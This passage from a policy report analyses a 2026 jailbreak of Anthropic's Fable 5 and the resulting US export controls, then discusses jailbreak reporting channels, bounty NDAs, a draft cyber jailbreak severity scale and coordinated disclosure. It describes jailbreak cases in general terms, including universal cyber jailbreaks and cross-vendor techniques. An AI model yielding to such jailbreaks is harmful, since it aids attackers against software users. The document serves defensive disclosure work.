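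Lawyers quickly questioned whether the Commerce Department had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the two grounds Lutnick gave: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods that could end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But people use Fable 5 over the internet and never receive a copy of it. The department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

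The jailbreak may have been only part of the government's reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group it was or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House never raised the subject when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

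Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on reporting by *The Washington Post*, describe an earlier loss of trust. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked it to. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

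Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the danger of letting the model spread. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. If he and the unnamed sources are right, a similar jailbreak of another company's model might not have produced the same response. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models then on the market as national security threats, because none was as capable as Mythos.

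### Whether the jailbreak was serious

Sacks gave the government's account on X the next day, saying that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had issued the order reluctantly when Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reported that he said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

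This argument holds even if the jailbreak was not severe. Anthropic had itself warned that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release without protection. A credible partner then reported a flaw in that protection, and officials had no quick way to find out how serious it was. A short pause would have lost the company some revenue and goodwill, but a serious failure could have done far more harm to other people. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* adds that Anthropic had publicly welcomed an executive order of 2 June on voluntary government review of new models, then released Fable 5 before the review process existed.

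A source close to the company told Axios, however, that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government did not object. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites another source as saying that Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to deploy the model.

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company tested several less capable models on the same vulnerabilities, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified them. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic therefore classed the finding as a minor jailbreak that had reached only into the classifiers' safety margin. It warned that if the government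 recalled models over findings like this, all developers would have to stop releasing models.

Anthropic's account changed somewhat. On 12 June it wrote that it had seen the technique used to identify a few minor vulnerabilities already publicly known. It did not mention the exploit code until 30 June, along with the test results. The code seems to have been as unremarkable as the company claimed, but readers of the first statement would not have known it existed.

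Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and agreed with the company. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had shown the model doing ordinary defensive work, as it was supposed to. About 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes their judgement that Anthropic's models are "quite good at finding flaws" but "not uniquely good".

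Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI policy, who called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A company that expects a shutdown if it reports a jailbreak has a reason not to report it.

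Anthropic and the officials were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence about what Fable 5 produced in Amazon's tests, but weaker evidence about what the same technique could have produced on harder targets, where only a Mythos-class model would succeed. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to that class, while officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous ones. An independent team could have tried the technique on difficult software and compared the results with those of other models, but hardly in the 90 minutes Anthropic says it had. Two weeks later, CNAS still described the severity as contested and blamed the lack of a standing process for assessing jailbreaks. Anthropic and several of its partners have since begun drafting a severity scale.

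Later testing partly supported Anthropic's position. Kessler told the House committee that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is hard to reconcile with the idea that the original safeguards were so poor that the model had to come down the same day, though CAISI could hold it and still think that one flaw needed fixing.

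### Restoring the models

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic could not promise this, and many security experts think that no developer can. By Thursday, *Politico* was reporting a more achievable plan, in which the company and the government would agree on how to judge future jailbreaks.

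Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under the full restrictions. Mythos 5 therefore returned first, even though it had fewer safeguards and the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5. This makes sense if the government mainly cared about who could use the underlying model. It could approve Mythos 5 users by name, while Fable 5 relied on its safeguards to be safe for users the government had not vetted.

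He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July.

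### The new classifier

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training an improved safety classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It announced no change to the underlying model. The company found that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and a classifier that recognises one technique may miss variations on it.

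When the new classifier blocks a request, the request still goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If those tests were right, the fix did little to keep that information from an attacker. The government had feared that an attacker would use the technique to get further with a much stronger model, and the fix did prevent that.

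The repair also made Fable 5 less useful to programmers. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. It promised to refine the classifier to better distinguish misuse from ordinary work. Log4j's users had to install several updates in a month, and Fable 5's users should likewise have been prepared for further repairs.

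### How the response compares with Log4Shell

| | Log4Shell, 2021 | Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Chen emailed Apache on 24 November | Amazon told Anthropic soon after the launch on 9 June, and the government by 11 June |
| First emergency measure | Each owner applied a stopgap or disconnected machines | Anthropic suspended both models for everyone on 12 June |
| Repair | First patch on 10 December, then three more releases that month | New classifier in use when Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
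| Who had to act | The maintainers, companies with Log4j in their products, and everyone who ran those products | Anthropic, the US government, cloud partners, and customers who had built Fable 5 into their own systems |
| What users lost | Staff time, some services during shutdowns, and lookups in log messages | Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and afterwards the answers to some harmless requests |

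Apache released its first patch 16 days after receiving a private report. Fable 5 returned, with a classifier as the fix, 20 days after the government heard from Amazon. Some of those 20 days were spent on negotiations, and Anthropic has not said when the classifier was ready, so it may well have finished the engineering in less time than Apache did.

The bigger difference was how long users stayed exposed. Log4j was still running on vulnerable machines while its maintainers wrote the patch, and many owners took much longer to install it. Fable 5 was available with the reported weakness for less than four days, and once the model went offline, nobody could use the jailbreak.

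Suspending the model was a blunt stopgap, though. Anthropic could probably have widened its existing filter to send most cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready, and users would have kept the model for everything else. Officials' accounts of Friday's calls describe only a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the model. Once Lutnick had issued the order, a wider filter would not have helped, because the order restricted users by nationality, not by what they asked.

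Far fewer parties had to act than in the Log4j emergency, but Anthropic's business customers had some of the same trouble finding what was affected. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for every internal tool and customer product that might call either model. Some products automatically adopt the newest model, and others reach it through an outside supplier, so a company could be using Fable 5 without having chosen it. The law firm also warned that a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer stepped in. Missing one of these connections could interrupt a service or create a legal problem, which is less serious than the server takeover that a missed copy of Log4j could allow.

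Fable 5's users lost the whole model overnight, whereas Log4j's users kept nearly all of the software's functions after patching it. Users abroad also learned that a foreign government could take the model from them. Al Carns, a member of the UK parliament, said that British hospitals had been piloting it. Defenders were cut off too. Glasswing partners used Mythos 5 to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software, and even the approved American organisations went without it for two weeks because of a jailbreak in Fable 5's safeguards.

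## Receiving a report and rating its severity

Amazon's researchers could report their Fable 5 jailbreak directly to Anthropic because the two companies already worked together. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such connection, so they need a contact address and some assurance that the developer will not sue them. Their report needs to give the developer enough detail to reproduce the jailbreak and judge how dangerous it is.

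### What a usable report contains

Chen Zhaojun told Apache where the faulty Log4j code was and sent a working demonstration. Nobody can point to the faulty line in a jailbroken model, so a person reporting a jailbreak has to describe the conditions in which it worked, including the model, its version and how they accessed it. A prompt that works on the developer's website may fail in another company's product, which may add instructions or filters. Developers also told Longpre and colleagues that they need the user's location, because local laws differ.

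The exact prompts and answers let the developer try the jailbreak. A model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, so it helps to know how many attempts the jailbreak took. The developer will also want to know which other requests it unlocked and whether it worked on other companies' models.

Some evidence is dangerous to share. When Rich Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in October 2025, he redacted the model's step-by-step instructions for building a chemical weapon. Other evidence, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to possess whatever the reason. A reporting form should warn people not to attach such material, but Longpre and colleagues found guidance on this in only one of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, the AI Incident Database.

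The people who receive reports want longer forms than researchers want to fill in. The forms in the survey ranged from 7 fields, in one of OpenAI's, to 53 in one from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. FLARE-AI, the common reporting system that Longpre and colleagues propose, has six required fields and shows others only when earlier answers make them relevant. It can send the same report to several organisations, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models does not have to fill in four forms.

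Much of the staff time spent reading reports can go on bad ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute warned of these overheads and advised developers to address known weaknesses before inviting reports. They also recommended giving each report a unique identifier to track it. Anthropic's rules for its general bug bounty require a working demonstration, and the company may close reports from automated scanners or AI systems if the reports are wrong or purely theoretical.

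### What researchers need from the developer

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and found that many AI researchers did not know they could report flaws to OpenAI and Anthropic, or were unsure which channel to use. Of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, only three let people stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

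Anthropic has an email address for reporting jailbreaks, but it is easy to miss. The company publishes a small file on its website to show security researchers where to report problems. The file links to a form on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for many companies. Anthropic uses the same form for its general bug bounty, which covers flaws in its code and infrastructure. The bounty's rules, posted on 7 May 2026, exclude jailbreaks, and researchers have to read further in them to find the separate email address.

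Under the same rules, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, however serious it is. Fable 5 went from launch to shutdown in that time. The rules set no deadline for a fix and promise only prompt action. A developer could tie its response times to severity, so that an engineer sees a universal jailbreak within hours and minor ones later. Illinois takes a similar approach to the reports that large developers must make themselves. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin for security researchers, explains that a state law signed in July gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

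Researchers also need legal protection, because they cannot test a safeguard without asking for things the developer forbids. Anthropic offers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith, but reserves the right to decide who has done so. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also forbids researchers to demand payment as a condition of disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a safe harbour may not clearly apply to jailbreaks when a company has excluded them from its security programme. A developer could remove this doubt by adding one sentence that names jailbreak testing, though its promise would still not bind prosecutors or other companies.

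Researchers can also recognize a bypass more easily if they know what the safeguards are supposed to block. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a detailed list of cybersecurity uses, divided into four groups. The classifiers should block "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits or breaking into systems, which is also part of security professionals' work. They block many but not all requests in the "low-risk dual use" group, including searches for vulnerabilities that other models can already find. They should allow "benign" work, such as debugging. A researcher who gets Fable 5 to write ransomware can therefore be sure they have found a bypass, but using it to find a simple bug may be what Anthropic intended.

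### Where the five companies take jailbreak reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the leading developers' channels in August 2026. The table combines their findings with Anthropic's own rules.

| Company | Where a jailbreak report can go | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, a bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an email address for others | The cyber programme is open to anyone and requires no secrecy agreement, but pays nothing. The weapons bounty requires one, and the company chooses who may join |
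| OpenAI | A bounty for jailbreaks related to the same kinds of weapon | The company chooses who may join and requires a secrecy agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside its products | No space to describe the method, and no assurance of a response |
| Meta | No dedicated channel | Any disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | An email address for safety problems | Barton-Cooper's report of a universal jailbreak received only an automated reply |

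Anthropic opened its cyber programme after the Fable 5 shutdown. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why it is so much more open than the weapons bounty, since the risks in biology and chemistry are at least as serious. This is plausible, but secrecy is also easier to justify for weapons because defenders can't patch against a toxin recipe as they can a known software flaw.

Google accepts some attacks on its models through its ordinary security programme, but directs complaints about what a model says to its products' feedback tools because, it says, such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who dispute this, tried the feedback tools. They received no acknowledgement after giving an answer a thumbs-down, and the legal form came with a warning that Google might take no action. Even if Google is right about how long a fix takes,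 that doesn't justify a poor reporting channel, because a company that needs months to repair a weakness has more reason to hear about it early and look for a stopgap.

Companies may also have a legal reason not to want reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of a risk could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Ignoring a report is a poor defence, though, because the researcher who sent it also has a copy.

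### Secrecy agreements in bounty programmes

Participants in both weapons bounties must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them from sharing what they find. This is reasonable because a working jailbreak published before the developer blocks it would let anyone obtain the same dangerous instructions. Log4j's maintainers had no contract with Chen and relied on his promise of silence, which he kept. But an AI developer that invites many strangers to attack its model cannot know whether each of them will keep quiet.

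Most objections concern how long the agreements last and how much they cover. Anthropic's weapons bounty bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast this with the older practice in software security, where researchers kept quiet for a few months while the company prepared a fix but could meanwhile tell others whose products had the same flaw. The bounty agreements leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell any company other than the one running the bounty.

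A researcher whose report the company rejects must also stay silent and has nobody to appeal to. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and later reviewed Amazon's Fable 5 report for Anthropic, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some skilled people apparently will not sign one. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News largely criticised OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, and one interested in the work said an NDA was "a lot to ask". People who refuse can still post their jailbreaks on X, so a very strict agreement may lead to more early publication. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid, legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

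Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. Researchers would keep dangerous answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers at any time. This would keep the most important protection, because an attacker needs the working prompt and gains much less from learning that a jailbreak once existed. Anthropic's cyber programme already lets people publish at a time agreed with the company and report the same jailbreak to other developers. The programme shows that a large developer is willing to work this way, but it is new and covers only one model, so it does not yet show that the arrangement produces better reports.

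### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Once a developer has reproduced a jailbreak, it has to decide how urgently to respond. In the argument over Fable 5, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners (Quartz, 2026). The scale covers only cybersecurity.

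Two of the scale's four axes describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two describe how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could get the same help from existing tools | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works for many targets and kinds of attack |
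| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | The jailbreak works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | The technique is public or very easy to find |

Capability gain is about hacking skill and ease of weaponisation is about skill with language models, so a jailbreak could help expert hackers a great deal and still require an expert prompter to make it work. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain. If the model produces twenty supposed exploits and only one works, the attacker needs enough expertise to tell which one.

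The rater adds the four scores, and the total places the jailbreak in one of five bands: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, however, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack copied from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

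Raters can raise the calculated band but not lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced a single answer serious enough to require a response, such as one that identifies a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something so basic to the model that a repair will take a long time. Or it may combine with other unrepaired jailbreaks to create a greater danger than any of them alone.

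A rule that ratings can only go up guards against a developer downplaying its own failures, but it does not correct mistakes in the original scores. Apache made such a mistake when it first rated the second Log4j flaw 3.7 before raising the score to 9.0. An AI developer can make the same mistake if it scores a jailbreak by the first few answers the technique produces.

Scoring discoverability also lowers a jailbreak's score while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, then raises the score if the jailbreak becomes public. This is reasonable if the rating measures current danger. But a developer that delays fixing a secret jailbreak because of its low score could have no fix ready when it becomes public, much as Apache was unprepared when the Log4Shell exploit appeared on Twitter.

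### How it compares with other scales

Anthropic modelled its proposal on CVSS, the severity scale for software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes CVSS as a useful common language but warns against using a severity score to decide what to fix first. US government departments used scores this way for years, but CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a decision method called SSVC, because a CVSS base score leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet.

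The CJS scale accounts for more of the circumstances than a CVSS base score does, since capability gain and discoverability change with the world outside the model, but it leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre had already listed this as an open research question. A developer usually cannot see what each customer has connected to its model, so customers would have to assess that part themselves. Resilient Cyber doubts that most will, since few companies ever adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances.

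Other jailbreak scales measure different things. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI run by Mozilla, scores a technique from 0 to 10 by how widely and how well it works. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects unlocked + 0.3 × average fidelity of the answers)

In 0DIN's example, a technique works on 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, and gets answers on 2 of 3 test topics with an average fidelity of 80%. It scores 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95. The formula has no term for capability gain. A technique that worked perfectly on every model would score 10 even if all the answers were in a public library, while the CJS scale would rate it zero. 0DIN's score is more useful for showing how weak safeguards are across the industry, but the CJS scale gives a better idea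 of how much worse off potential victims are.

A shared standard may be on its way. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style system in November that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, which is unsurprising because Anthropic belongs to the Forum. The Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI was not a member. In late November Anthropic was still calling its own scale an early draft. The security organisation OWASP has a separate system, AIVSS, which had reached version 0.8 by the summer and covers many kinds of AI flaw besides jailbreaks.

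### Log4Shell on the jailbreak scale

Anthropic illustrates the scale with two hypothetical jailbreaks in which a model finds the Log4Shell flaw in Log4j's code. The first happens in December 2021, before anyone has disclosed the flaw. No other tool or model can find it at the time, so the jailbreak gives the attacker something new and valuable. The second happens today, when every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. The gain differs because the baseline, meaning what attackers can already do without the model, has changed.

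Log4Shell also shows why raters need to be able to raise a score. A technique that finds only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and if its discoverer reports it privately, it also scores zero for discoverability. A technique that found only Log4Shell could therefore get a modest total, even though Log4Shell became one of the worst software flaws on record. Log4Shell was a new, critical flaw in widely used software, which Anthropic gives as a reason to raise a rating.

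Log4Shell is still dangerous despite the CJS-0 rating today. Its CVSS score is still 10.0 because that score describes the flaw, and a server running the old code is as easy to take over as it was in 2021. The CJS rating describes only how much the jailbroken model adds to an attacker's existing means of finding the flaw. If the model instead broke into hundreds of unpatched servers at a time by itself, the capability gain might well be above zero, even though the flaw is old.

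### Whether harm available elsewhere should count

There is a strong case for rating a jailbreak as less severe if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. Blocking one source of that help protects almost nobody and takes engineers away from jailbreaks that matter more. It can also hinder defenders, who use models to find flaws in their own software, because a classifier that blocks everything an attacker might want also blocks much of this work. Anthropic argues that if many widely available models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it as well.

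The weakness in this reasoning is that every developer can point to the others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, the safety research group that Gleave leads, measured what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. If whatever an attacker can get from a jailbroken Grok counts as already available, then a new jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks only the same help rates zero. One developer's weak safeguards would lower the severity ratings of everyone else's failures, and each company could truthfully say that fixing its own model would make little difference.

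One remedy would be to define the baseline as public tools, open-weight models, and anything hosted models give ordinary users without a jailbreak. Public tools and open-weight models count because nobody can take them back. Help that another hosted model gives only when jailbroken should not count, because its developer can still fix that model. Two developers with the same weakness would then both have to fix it, and neither could cite the other's model as a reason not to.

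A zero rating also depends on which examples the raters tried, as the dispute over Amazon's Fable 5 report showed. Before giving a jailbreak a zero, the developer should test it on tasks that only its strongest model can do. It should also keep the technique on file and try it again on each new model, because the same technique may get something much more dangerous out of a later model.

Help that is freely available elsewhere should count for very little in deciding how fast to respond, and certainly should not lead a developer to shut down a model. But it is still evidence that a safeguard failed, and the developer should record it as a failure.

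### GPT-5.6 as a hard case

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the same questions in the weeks after Fable 5 came back. On 26 June, OpenAI gave a preview to a small group of partners approved by the US government. It released the model publicly on 9 July, a day after the White House cleared a wider release. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model before launch with privileged access. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *Policy Pulse*, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, "often developed within hours". Some let the model carry out long tasks by itself, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them.

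On its face, this was worse than what Amazon had found in Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had only gotten help that weaker models could also give, whereas the institute's jailbreaks allowed a whole field of forbidden work. Yet the US government had shut down Fable 5 over the narrower finding and allowed GPT-5.6 to go on sale. It is unclear how much the White House knew about the institute's results when it cleared the release.

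The institute's jailbreaks would probably score high for breadth on the CJS scale. They may also score high for ease of weaponisation, since the model could carry out much of an attack without help. They could score zero for discoverability because a trusted reporter held them in confidence, but that score would be misleading. If expert testers needed only hours, other skilled people might soon find their own jailbreak, although they would lack the institute's privileged access. Capability gain is the hardest axis to judge because it depends on how the resulting exploits compared with what attackers could already produce. Unless that gain was zero, the jailbreaks would probably rate near the top of the scale.

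A high rating would not by itself show that OpenAI was wrong to release the model. The institute found the jailbreaks before launch, when OpenAI could still block them, and FAR.AI's testers failed to break the model's safeguards later in July. FAR.AI's result doesn't invalidate the institute's, because the two teams had different access and may have tested different versions of the safeguards. A determined attacker might also do better than FAR.AI did. Still, a jailbreak is much less dangerous once it stops working, however high its original rating.

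The CJS scale rates a jailbreak as the tester found it. Someone deciding on a release also needs to know whether the developer has repaired the weakness, whether independent testers have tried to get past the repair, and how quickly they succeeded, which suggests how soon the next universal jailbreak will appear. If developers published this information with a severity rating, governments would have a reason to treat similar cases alike. Without both, outsiders could see that officials had treated one company more severely than another, but not why.

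### Who should settle a disputed rating

The developer is in the best position to give the first rating because it can immediately reproduce the jailbreak, check its records for signs that others have used it, and put a temporary fix in place. But it also has a reason to give a low rating. Developers advertise how well their models withstand attack, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, and admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Most developers also rate reports by unpublished criteria, so a researcher who disagrees with a rating cannot show where it went wrong.

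Companies can disagree in good faith about whether much the same behaviour is a vulnerability. *Policy Pulse* describes a flaw, found by the security company Wiz in six AI coding assistants, that could trick users into approving changes to files outside their project. Amazon and Cursor fixed it and assigned it CVE numbers. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, though it had added a relevant warning before Wiz's report arrived. Jailbreaks will produce more disputes of this kind, since a request near the edge of a policy can look like an attack to one reader and ordinary work to another.

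Governments have the clearest claim to judge a threat to national security, and their technical institutes have tested models before release. But in June the officials who decided that Fable 5 was dangerous were also the ones who could shut it down, and they did so before anyone outside the government had reviewed their evidence. An industry body has the opposite problem. The Frontier Model Forum knows the technology well, but the companies that fund it are the ones whose models it would be rating. Resilient Cyber raises the same concern about who should own the scale and suggests handing it to an organisation such as OWASP. (Its author is a founding member of OWASP's AIVSS project, and says so.)

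Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more practical way to settle individual disputes. A researcher could appeal to an independent expert, who would grade the jailbreak against published criteria. The developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and would have to publish how often it did so. To judge capability gain, the expert would have to go beyond the original report by trying the technique on harder targets and running the same tasks on weaker models, so the developer would have to provide access and pay for the computing.

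Such a system would need enough staff to decide appeals quickly, because a decision that takes months would come too late for a jailbreak that already works. In software security, analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database score flaws independently of the companies that made the software. By the end of 2025, the database had a backlog of more than 27,000 entries awaiting this analysis, according to an audit reported in *Policy Pulse*.

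Developers should therefore make the initial severity rating and act on it immediately, but someone outside the company should make the final decision if the rating is disputed. If a credible reporter argues for a higher rating, the developer should act on that rating for the few days an appeal takes, provided it can do so with an easily reversed measure, such as a stricter classifier. A government institute could hear appeals that concern national security, and an independent expert could hear the rest. Someone inside the company also needs the authority to act on the result. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has this authority.

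## Deciding whom to tell and when to publish

A developer can use a severity rating to decide how quickly to act on a jailbreak, but also has to decide who else should hear about it, and how soon. Other companies' models may have the same weakness, and a government may be able to protect likely victims. But anyone who learns of an unfixed jailbreak could leak it, so the developer should give each recipient only as much detail as they can use.

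### Why publication can usually wait for the repair

Apache had to disclose Log4Shell publicly because its patch protected nobody until the people running Log4j installed it. But the developer of a hosted model can fix a jailbreak without users installing anything. Fable 5's users, for example, would have received the new classifier even if Anthropic had never mentioned the jailbreak.

Publishing a failure lets outsiders judge a developer's safeguards and check that it keeps its promises, and it helps researchers learn which defences fail. It also reaches companies that have the same weakness but that the developer did not think to warn. These benefits rarely depend on publishing while the jailbreak still works, so the developer can normally finish the repair first. It should publish sooner if attackers are already using the technique, or if the repair will take a long time and the likely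 victims could protect themselves in the meantime.

A fix to a hosted model is also easier to keep quiet than a software patch. Attackers can work out a software flaw by studying its patch, but they can't inspect a classifier that runs on the developer's own servers. Only attackers who already had a prompt may notice that it has stopped working.

Publication is harder to get right for an open-weight model. Deployers need a warning so that they can add a filter or move to a safer version. But people who want to misuse the model will learn from the same warning that there is a technique worth looking for, and they can keep their vulnerable copies indefinitely. A leaked jailbreak mostly helps people who lack the skill or hardware to fine-tune the refusals away, so the developer should warn deployers quickly, without including the jailbreak prompt.

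### Other developers with the same weakness

Other affected developers have the best claim to full details, because they need the actual prompts to test the technique on their own models and train their classifiers to block it. They can run the test within hours. But a leak would endanger every company that had not finished its repair.

The CERT Coordination Center has already handled jailbreaks this way. One of its first notices, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), described a jailbreak of one company's product. Three months later, its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covered two techniques that worked, with almost identical wording, on several companies' services. One technique affected eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service.

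The centre notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, for Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days to respond, while X had 17. When an embargo has a single end date, the last company notified gets the least time, so the coordinator should identify all the affected companies before the embargo begins. It can do this by trying the technique on every leading model itself.

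According to the notice, various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. The only reply it included was from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural flaw. The other six companies were listed with no statement and a status of "unknown", so customers could not tell from the notice which models were still vulnerable. The centre rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, which may be why so few companies replied.

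It is hard to cover hosted and open-weight models with the same embargo. Some holders of an open-weight model will never repair their copies, so an embargo that lasts until every copy is repaired would never end. The coordinator should set a date by which the hosted models ought to be fixed, then publish a warning for people who run open-weight models.

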